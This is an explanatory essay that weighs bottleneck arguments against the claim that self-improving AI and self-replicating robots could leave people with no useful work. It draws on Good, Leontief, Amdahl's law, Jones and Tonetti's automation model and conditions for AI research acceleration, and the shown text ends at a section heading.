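# Could machines that build better machines leave people with nothing useful to do? The claim and the bottleneck arguments

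## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving their successors. Some of this already happens. AI companies use their models to write code for the next models, and Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing code themselves. Robots that build robots with no human help are a more distant prospect. Some forecasters conclude that the two together will eventually leave people with little or nothing useful to do. Others reply that some input that only people can supply will stay scarce, or at least stay scarce for a long time.

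The claim is a chain of four links:

1. AI systems take over the research that produces better AI (the research link).
2. The better AI controls robots well enough to do physical work (the robot link).
3. Those robots build more robots, along with the chips and power plants that robots and AI run on (the replication link).
4. No step along the way needs a person (the no-people link).

The claim depends mostly on the last link in the argument. It is about full automation, in which machines can do every step. If machines could do only ninety-nine steps in a hundred, people would still be needed for the remaining one. Almost all the automation we can observe today is partial in this way.

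### Good's machine and Leontief's horses

The research link goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one to match the baby Newton for slightly more money. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. After that, human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good also expected efficient "low-grade robots", designed by the main machines, to cause unemployment. He guessed the date would be 1978.

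Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) presented the version of the claim that people still quote. In this version, an ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make.

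The reasoning is hard to fault if one accepts the definition of the machine as better than people at everything. That is a strong assumption, and the argument is no guide to a world where machines are better at most things but very bad at a few. The argument also covers only design. Someone or something still has to mine the ore and build the factory before a better chip design can become a chip.

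An early bottleneck argument appears at the end of Good's 1962 essay, where an editor of the volume added a dissenting paragraph. The editor wrote that some scientific problems might stay intractable even for a very good artificial intelligence, and that human scientists might keep an advantage by drawing clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor had psychical research in mind, but people still make the argument with other examples.

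In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared workers with the horses that tractors had replaced on farms. In a 1983 chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering, reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that assuming a displaced worker will necessarily find a job in another industry is as invalid as assuming that displaced horses could have found other work. He argued that lower wages would delay the replacement only for a while, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor, because tractors keep improving and a horse's rations can be cut only so far. The only human faculty that seemed irreplaceable to him was creative imagination.

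The US horse population fell by 85% between 1910 and 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. The same essay notes that human unemployment seemed to be following the path Leontief predicted until 1982, when it topped 10%, but that its long rise ended there. One likely reason is that horses had little to offer except muscle, while a clerk whose arithmetic went to a machine could move to work the machine could not do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, but that AI may break this pattern because it competes across nearly all cognitive work at once. The years since 1982 therefore count against Leontief's timing, but they are weak evidence about full automation, which nobody has yet tried.

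Leontief's other example is harder to reconcile with the view that bottlenecks protect workers. Telephone exchanges once needed thousands of switchboard operators to handle a million long-distance calls, then several hundred, then a few dozen. Output per operator rose as their numbers fell. It would peak with one operator left, then become infinite when that operator was gone. The same productivity figures can therefore describe a worker who is the last scarce input or one who is about to be replaced.

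### Two loops, and why one is slower

Two feedback loops drive the chain. In the research loop, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. In the production loop, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories.

The production loop would remove an old limit on growth. If a company doubles its machines but not its staff, its output does not double, because nobody is there to run the extra machines. In Binder's words, "you cannot manufacture new workers", but a company could manufacture robots that do workers' jobs. Twice as many robots with twice as many tools could then make about twice as much, including twice as many robots.

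Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how long one turn of each loop takes. For AI software, the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, though developers can improve a finished model much faster. Chip design is also research, but its improvements take longer to have an effect. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but at recent rates they would need about a year to print as many chips as the world already has. The production loop requires building new chip factories, which takes years, as well as mines, power stations and robot plants.

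Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the work in the same order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate training data by watching their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on knowledge that specialists pass from master to apprentice, mostly outside the AI companies. Building and running chip factories involves all kinds of physical work, and robotics has advanced slowly compared with other parts of AI.

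The lags could shrink. Davidson and colleagues argue that the parts with short lags will come first and produce AI that finds ways to shorten the long ones, for instance by inventing faster ways to build factories. That is plausible if software improves a lot before progress stalls, but if it stalls early, the production loop starts with today's construction times.

The loops also depend on each other less than the chain suggests. Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year assumes no recursive self-improvement. It requires AI that can do human cognitive work, but human researchers could develop that through ordinary research. The research loop, however, may need robots sooner than its enthusiasts think. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a point at which more disembodied intelligence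 is no longer worth its cost, because everyone already has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every tiny decision and another chip earns less than it cost to make.

### What counts as a bottleneck

A task is one step of production or research that a person or a machine can perform. In a bakery, kneading, shaping and baking are tasks. Dough and oven space are complements because the bakery needs them together. A kneading machine and kneading by hand are substitutes because one can replace the other. A bottleneck, which economists also call a "weak link", is a scarce task or input that production needs, so more of everything else adds little output. For example, once the oven is full, a second kneading machine yields no extra bread.

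A machine can substitute for a worker at one task and complement the same worker at the next. A kneading machine replaces the baker's work at kneading, but it also produces more dough to shape, which makes the baker's shaping more valuable. A shaping machine could then replace that work as well. Much of the disagreement between economists and AI forecasters is about whether machines will take over the remaining tasks too. 80,000 Hours reports that most economists who model AI implicitly treat it as a complement to workers, and that models with robots that can fully substitute for workers almost always produce explosive growth.

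Some bottlenecks limit how much a process can produce, and others only slow it. An oven that holds 200 loaves sets a ceiling on each batch. Dough that has to rise overnight only causes a delay, because a bakery with enough bowls can still make as much bread as it likes, a night later. Delays matter more in a feedback loop, where each round has to finish before the next can build on it, so they set the pace of growth but not the final size. The years it takes to build a chip factory are a delay, while a mineral with no substitute and no further deposits would set a ceiling.

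Ceilings on production can also be temporary. Binder supposes that people must still handle one task in twenty. Workers whom machines have freed from the other nineteen can move to that one, so production can grow twenty-fold before it runs out of workers. By then, Binder thinks, somebody will probably have automated the remaining task. The arithmetic is sound as long as the freed workers can learn the job, which Leontief refused to assume. The prediction that the last task will be automated in time is a guess about engineering.

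A human bottleneck can be permanent only under much stricter conditions. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, which likely includes producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, must expand (or become endlessly more valuable) if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, which likely includes arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support, can stay the same size while everything else grows. Restrepo proves that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work if any job can be reproduced with a finite amount of computing and the supply of computing grows without limit. Given these premises, the result is not very surprising, because there will eventually be enough computing to do every job that growth depends on.

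*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) relaxes the premises one at a time. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as handling objects, are often hard for machines.) If computing grows without limit, human labour lasts in essential work only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. If computing has a ceiling, it can be enough for such a task to be very expensive to automate. The second condition looks much easier to meet, since the cost of automating a task may never fall far enough. It is hard to believe that a manual task is impossible to automate at any price, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled manipulators since the 1940s, as Binder notes.

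### Which link each objection denies

Some objections to the research link concern the quality and cost of automated research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that the recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Computers have no such check for choosing a hypothesis or recognising that an approach has failed, so training for these still relies on human judgement. The same article quotes the opposite forecast from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said in November 2026 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away". Scarce computing power is a separate objection, because even an excellent researcher has to wait for experiments to run. If these objections are right, self-improvement slows or stalls, but Binder's route to automated factories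 remains possible.

Moravec's paradox is an objection to the robot link. Binder answers that AI able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control that robots need. Arguments about construction times, raw materials and energy concern the replication link, and most of them describe delays or rising costs rather than fixed limits. Knowledge that exists only in the heads of factory staff would also delay replication until machines acquire it. Self-sufficient AI, meaning AI with enough machinery to maintain and expand itself without human labour, is impossible until the replication link holds in full.

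Unlike the other objections, those to the no-people link can hold even if machines can do everything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that humans "will indeed be missed" because, as the cost of doing the work falls, the scarce resource is human effort to verify that the machines did what somebody wanted. Laws that keep machines out of jobs such as lawyer or judge can also preserve a need for people. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect economic growth, does not yet include such rules, but its documentation lists them as a possible addition.

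Both objections identify real constraints, but neither constraint is inherently permanent. People keep the task of verification only while machines cannot do it reliably or people refuse to trust them with it. Legislatures can repeal laws. Binder adds that if a country bans the robots, the factories may be built in a neighboring country instead.

### Necessary, employable, influential

"Nothing useful to do" can mean that people are no longer necessary, no longer employable, or no longer influential. People are necessary if production would stop without them, employable if someone would pay them a living wage, and influential if others depend on them enough that they have a say.

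A pianist in a hotel lobby, for example, is not necessary, because a recording would do and the hotel would rent out nearly as many rooms with no music at all. The hotel still pays the pianist a living wage because guests enjoy live music. But if the pianist threatens to quit unless management changes its plans for the building, management will find another pianist or play recordings. It would listen to the same threat from the only engineer who understands the boiler.

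Most bottleneck arguments, if they succeed, show only that some people are necessary, and that may be very few. The telephone exchange with one operator left still needed a human, but not the thousands of others. Employability requires less in one respect, because people can be employable without being necessary. In Restrepo's model, machines can do all work, but people still earn positive wages because hiring a person frees computing power for something else. Those wages may not be enough to live on. Binder also expects that people may want humans to keep babysitting and singing, and doesn't see this as an obstacle to an industrial explosion.

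Leontief thought the comparison with horses failed because people have influence. He wrote in the 1979 article that human beings can reason and, in a democracy, vote. In the 1983 chapter he added that if horses could have voted, Congress might have paid to put 20 million of them out to pasture. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that voting would protect people. They argue that governments and markets have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people's labour and thought, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. In one of their scenarios, people stay rich through investments or public payments but gradually lose their say over the economy.

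## How one unautomated step limits the gain from automating the rest

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 days, and AI learns to do the work that takes up 90 of those days. If the AI is ten times faster, its part takes nine days. The person still needs ten days for the rest, so the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it can never be more than ten times faster.

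The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. If machines do a share f of the work s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work machines do (f) | Ten times faster (s = 10) | Instantly (s unlimited) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If the speed-up is 5.3, making the machines instant less than doubles it, and so does extending them from 90% to 99% of the work. Doing both raises it to 100. Only full automation, with f equal to 1, removes the limit on the speed-up.

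### From one project to a whole economy

Amdahl's law applies when the mix of work is fixed and the person starts on the remaining work as soon as the machine finishes its part. Neither condition has to hold in an economy. Producers can use more of whatever has become cheap and less of what is scarce. Workers whose jobs are automated may also lack the skills for the work that remains, as an accountant may be unable to wire a house.

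Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. With σ near zero, production follows a fixed recipe, so four hundred wheels and one engine still make only one car. With σ at 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Between zero and 1, adding more of the plentiful input helps less and less, and output has a ceiling that depends on the scarce one.

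The standard formula for this is the constant-elasticity production function. If a product needs many equally important tasks, and yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, then output is

Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5, both exponents equal −1, so output is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/yᵢ. A small yᵢ makes that sum large, so one neglected task lowers output.

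Now let machines make a share β of the tasks free, and start with every yᵢ equal to 1, so that output is also 1. The free tasks can grow without limit. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a huge yᵢ raised to that power shrinks to zero. Only the remaining tasks, a share 1−β, contribute to the average, and each contributes 1. The average is therefore 1−β, and output becomes

(1−β)^(σ/(σ−1)) if people stay at the tasks they already do.

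If the people whose tasks have become free move to the remaining ones, and do them equally well, each remaining task gets 1/(1−β) times as much labour. Output rises by that factor as well, to

(1−β)^(1/(σ−1)) if people move.

With 95% of tasks free, 1/(1−β) is 20:

| σ | Output if people stay put | Output if people move |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 (no gain) | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

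These gains are upper limits, because real machines cost money. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating nineteen out of twenty either leaves output unchanged or multiplies it by twenty, depending only on whether the displaced workers move to the remaining task.

### Binder's one task in twenty

Binder claims that twentyfold growth is still possible when one task in twenty needs people. This is the case in the table where σ is near zero and people move to the remaining task, and it matches Amdahl's ceiling for f = 0.95. The claim uses a very conservative assumption about substitution, since any higher σ would allow more than twentyfold growth, but its assumption that people can retrain and move is generous.

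Suppose only a fifth of the displaced workers can learn the remaining task. Out of every 100 workers, 5 already do it and 19 of the other 95 join them, making 24. If each unit of output requires a fixed amount of this work, production can grow 4.8-fold before it runs short of labour. If none of the displaced workers can learn the task, production can't grow at all until somebody automates it or trains newcomers.

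"One task in twenty" also has to mean one-twentieth of working hours. If five tasks out of a hundred are left unautomated and they fill a quarter of everyone's working time, automating the other 95 can raise output at most fourfold.

Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks by the time the economy reaches the ceiling. Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings. At Binder's estimate of about one doubling a year, engineers would have a little over four years, plus the several years Binder allows for the first robots and factories to build up. That might be enough for a task that is merely expensive to automate, but it is a short time for one that needs a new kind of machine.

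### O-rings and unlimited software

Economists often call a bottleneck task an "O-ring", after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 the shuttle launched in record cold, which made the seals brittle. They leaked, and the shuttle exploded. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quotes the economist Charles Jones on how the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 model of economic development.

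Kremer's model multiplies together the quality of the work at each step. Suppose a product has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of going right, and is worthless if any one of them fails. It succeeds about 35% of the time. If machines make nine of the steps perfect, it still succeeds only 90% of the time, because the person at the tenth step can still fail. Raising that person's reliability from 90% to 100% would have added about 4 percentage points to the success rate before the other steps were automated, but now adds 10, so a firm would pay more for a careful worker there.

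*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to growth. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate. A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

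In a talk in May 2026, Jones said that infinite software would make the United States just 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of the economy.

The calculation uses the stay-put formula, with s as software's share of spending instead of its share of tasks. Output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 1.02 when s = 0.02 and σ = 0.5. A 2% share gives a 2% gain only when σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.3, which Jones uses elsewhere, the gain is just under 1%.

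I find the number less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only the tasks that software does now.

 Software that learned to do an accountant's work would be taking over part of the much larger share that now goes to wages.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much output would rise if AI made all cognitive work free and unlimited. About two thirds of US income goes to labour, and the paper assumes that half of this, or one third of all income, pays for cognitive work. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, output rises by only about 18%, because the other two thirds of the economy still limit it. Conversable Economist reports a similar result from Jones's published essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%. The two results are consistent if the essay uses a σ of 0.2.

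In both calculations, the displaced workers stay idle. If everyone who did cognitive work instead moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double. The gain in the first calculation would then rise from about 18% to about 48%, but no further, because the machines and buildings that supply the last third of output would not have grown. The small gains apply to an economy just after the shock, before anyone has retrained or built anything.

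### How Jones and Tonetti account for past growth

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. In their model, every product needs a fixed list of complementary tasks. Machines and people are substitutes within each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Published estimates of how easily machines replace labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that these are upper limits for σ between tasks, because the estimates also include the effect of firms handing whole tasks to machines. They also point out that chips now hold 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of income going to the owners of computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown. The σ for AI research, where the inputs are researchers and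 computing power, is a separate and disputed number.

The accounting for US private business from 1950 to 2023 then runs as follows:

1. Productivity grew by 1.2% a year. This is total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the effect of having more workers and more machines.
2. Machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.
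3. The same people therefore crowded into fewer tasks. With σ = 0.3, that alone raises labour's productivity by 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4% a year.
4. Labour's measured productivity grew by 2.3% a year. Nothing is left over for people getting better at any given task, or for other general improvements.
5. The growth must therefore come from better machines. Machines account for about 35% of costs, so to produce 1.2% growth overall they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

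If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth that followed would not have happened. Improving machines at tasks they already do has a limited effect because the unautomated tasks are weak links that hold back total output.

The third step supports Binder's assumption about retraining. In this account, people moved to the remaining tasks for seventy years, and all of the growth in labour's productivity came from those moves. However, the moves took place over whole careers and generations rather than within a few years.

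The second step is the weakest. Jones and Tonetti got the automation figures by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They called this the key "weak link" in their results in the January 2026 version. The later version shows that if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the accounting would no longer show that better machines drove growth.

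### Which tasks machines take first

A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the person doing it. The firm gains nothing at first, because the two cost the same. The gain comes over the following years, as the machine keeps improving, whereas the person would not have improved. This is one reason the gains from automation arrive slowly in the model.

The result depends on costs falling smoothly. If a new AI model could suddenly do a task for a hundredth of the wage, the firm would gain at once. Such a sudden drop in cost seems more likely for software, which a company can copy to thousands of users in a day, than for the machines in the historical data.

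Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines first take over the tasks that need the most human labour. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines automate calculation, which people find laborious, before the physical tasks that people find easy.

If that is right, the last tasks will tend to be ones that many people can do, which supports Binder's argument. But Jones and Tonetti's own examples of work that may stay human for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. Many adults could learn to do the first two, but very few could play professional sports, even if many people lost their jobs elsewhere.

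### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation leads to more automation. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. They run the model with machines everywhere improving at one of two rates, either the past rate in private business as a whole or the rate in the computer industry.

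| | Historical pace | Computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but not within 75 years | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks stay human for good | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

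At the historical pace, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. Jones's figures in the slides for the May talk are slightly higher, with growth at the faster pace reaching 13% in 2040.

"Infinite income" shouldn't be taken literally, because the model leaves out limits such as land and energy. The dates for the faster pace also need care, since that simulation starts with growth at twice the actual US rate. It does show that the last human tasks hold back the explosion for about 40 years, even with every machine improving as computers do.

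If the last 3% of tasks were never automated, as in the bottom row of the table, output would still become much larger than today's. But once machines had made everything else plentiful, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at those remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

At the historical pace, growth would look the same for roughly the next 75 years whether or not some tasks permanently require humans. Growth figures from the coming decades would therefore provide little evidence about whether such tasks exist.

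### Is automation about to speed up?

The main objection is that the past is a poor guide to how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around 2030. After that, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks (σ) would hardly matter, because the scarce inputs would be things like energy.

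Jones and Tonetti's own equations suggest that this is the right thing to argue about. They give a rough measure of whether growth feeds on itself strongly enough to explode:

(human improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth rate

A value above 1 means that growth keeps accelerating even with a constant population. At the historical pace of automation, the measure is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. At the computer industry's pace, 4% a year, it is about 2, and lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces it only to about 1.6. Within this range, the speed of automation matters more than how rigid the recipe is.

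For people's share of tasks to fall from 19% to 1% in ten years, as Bayesian Investor forecasts, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining human tasks every year. The rate since 1950 has been 1.7% a year, and even in the computer industry it was about 4%. The forecast rests partly on the expectation that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. It may, but the cognitive results are not evidence that it will. However, most of Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so the data could hardly reflect a recent change.

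Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for assuming that new ideas improve machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. Inventors pursue profit, and a task that holds back the whole economy is very profitable to automate. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", a stock of AI labour that companies could expand by investing in it.

A bottleneck does attract inventors who could remove it, but they may take a long time to succeed. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since the 2005 DARPA race for driverless vehicles, despite an obvious reward for whoever got them to work. Digital workers would change the result only if they could do the tasks that people still do, because otherwise they would just add more of what is already plentiful.

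Other economists have used the same general approach and found that growth could be faster. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model with a network of innovations in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two camps mostly agree on the mechanism but disagree about how fast automation will advance, which historical data can't settle.

### Slow gains, then a sharp rise

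If production needs every task in fixed proportions, and people can move to the tasks that machines can't yet do, automating the first half of all tasks only doubles output. Automating 90% raises output to ten times its original level, and automating 99% raises it to a hundred times. Automating the last 1% removes the limit that human labor places on output. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few tasks, so output could grow modestly for a long time and then rise suddenly.

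Skills can make the early gains smaller still. *Workflows and Automation* considers workers who get better at one task by doing related ones. For example, a lawyer who never reads the documents may argue the case less well. When tasks are linked this way, automating the first few adds little or nothing, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay in practice. Automating the rest adds more, because nobody needs the practice any longer.

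Until machines can do every task, whatever input is scarce earns a high return. If people are scarce, their pay is high. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations with some permanently human tasks, all income eventually goes to labour and none to the owners of machines. Machines do almost all the work in that economy, but they are so plentiful that their services cost next to nothing.

Jones gives the example of radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid now than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them because AI would soon read scans better. Reading scans is only part of their job, and Jones argues that automating even 75% of a job's tasks can raise its pay. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that a radiologist freed from routine triage can give more attention to difficult diagnoses, which makes the remaining work better as well as scarcer.

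The high returns need not go to people, however. Jones lists the chipmaking machines built by the Dutch company ASML as another weak link. If the scarce input is a machine, a mineral or a supply of electricity, its owner collects the return. If the scarce task is one that few people can do, those few become rich while the rest compete with machines.

High pay does not show that a job is safe. A radiologist's wage may rise as machines take over each task, until they take over the last one. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over all of their tasks at once and leaves none that they could be paid more to do.

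## When AI that improves AI speeds up its own progress

Jones and Tonetti's model covers research in general. In AI research, a better system can also help build the next one, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

AI that improves AI doesn't necessarily speed up its own progress, even if it does all of the research. Suppose AI systems replace every researcher at an AI company, and each new model is a better researcher than the last. The models find the easy improvements first. If the difficulty of finding the rest grows faster than the models' research ability, each improvement takes longer than the one before.

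A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes an extreme case in which a machine's rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine that went from 1,000 to 1,000,000 on some scale of intelligence would improve just twice as fast as before, and its intelligence over time would look almost like a straight line. The post's author compares this with the diminishing returns in chess. Nobody can know for sure whether machine design works the same way, but the author, who has studied computational complexity theory (which asks how much more computers can achieve with more resources), finds it very plausible. The possibility is enough to show that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

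### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a loop speeds up. They separate three claims that people often run together:

- AI could do all AI research as well and as cheaply as people. (Companies might still employ people, because of regulation or slow adoption.)
- AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. This is self-sustaining acceleration.
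- AI capabilities could become infinite in a finite time. This is the strict meaning of "intelligence explosion".

None of these guarantees the next.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, so it doubles if new methods halve the computing power needed. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Capabilities are what the trained model can do, and they depend on both algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used in training. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

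Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. First, existing methods can directly make new ones easier or harder to find. The self-feedback is the elasticity that measures this effect. Second, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models do more research. The strength of this core loop is the product of two elasticities. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.6%, its strength is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

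Progress then accelerates on its own if

self-feedback + core loop > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured relative to current efficiency. Once efficiency has doubled, the next doubling requires twice as large an improvement, so the pace of discovery must also double for growth to stay steady. Growth slows if the total is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1.

Take a self-feedback of 0.4, and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The number of researchers and chips stays fixed throughout.

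| Core loop | Total | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 (fading) | 14.8 months | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 (steady) | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.1 (accelerating) | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times more efficient. With a total of 1.1, those doublings arrive only two and a half years sooner than with steady growth, so a self-sustaining acceleration can look undramatic for years.

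If the elasticities in the bottom row never changed, each doubling would take 7% less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than such models suggest, because the time each turn of the loop takes has to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the paper's examples, quoted in a reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter, turns that take a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, all fit into one year, but turns that take a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, add up to an unlimited time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new model takes about three months, so a loop that has to wait for training can't reach infinite progress in a finite time, although it can still grow faster than exponentially.

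In industries from farming to semiconductors, the feedback from progress to further progress has by itself been well below 1, and steady progress has needed ever more researchers. AI's staff and computing power have also grown fast, so its rapid progress so far is compatible with a feedback loop that would fade without that growth.

The condition for acceleration does not directly involve people. Progress could accelerate while people still did part of the research, or slow down after machines had taken over all of it. A research step that only people can do matters indirectly, because further gains in AI capability would then add less and less to research progress, as in Amdahl's law. Shortages of computing power or data could have the same effect, making any acceleration brief or limiting it to the skills that AI research needs.

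### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product that must exceed 1:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to one 2024 estimate, efficiency triples every year. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold. The paper therefore assumes that research effort also tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

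The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Doubling the computing power used in training has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points. The paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

These two figures set the threshold for the middle term. With a return of 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

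The estimate of how much each point has actually raised productivity is rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies then had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic engineers surveyed for the documentation of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

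The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. They also point out that labour is only one input to research, so making people's tasks four times faster does not make research four times faster.

The threshold is also uncertain. Other estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold a year (for training at the largest scale) to tenfold. If research effort still triples every year, the 2.5-fold figure raises the threshold to 18%, while the tenfold figure lowers it to 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. But research effort may be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

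METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and employs two of the authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It considers the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The authors believe that the value of a point is rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 100-fold growth at OpenAI also suggests this, since a company would be unlikely to move so much computing power to AI coding tools unless they had become more useful. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so if the value has been rising, the latest point is worth more than that. If the value had risen in a straight line from zero, the latest point would be worth about 17%, above the threshold. This is only an illustration, and it assumes the engineers' fourfold gain is accurate, but it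 shows that we can't judge how strong the loop is today from the 9% average.

### What full automation would change

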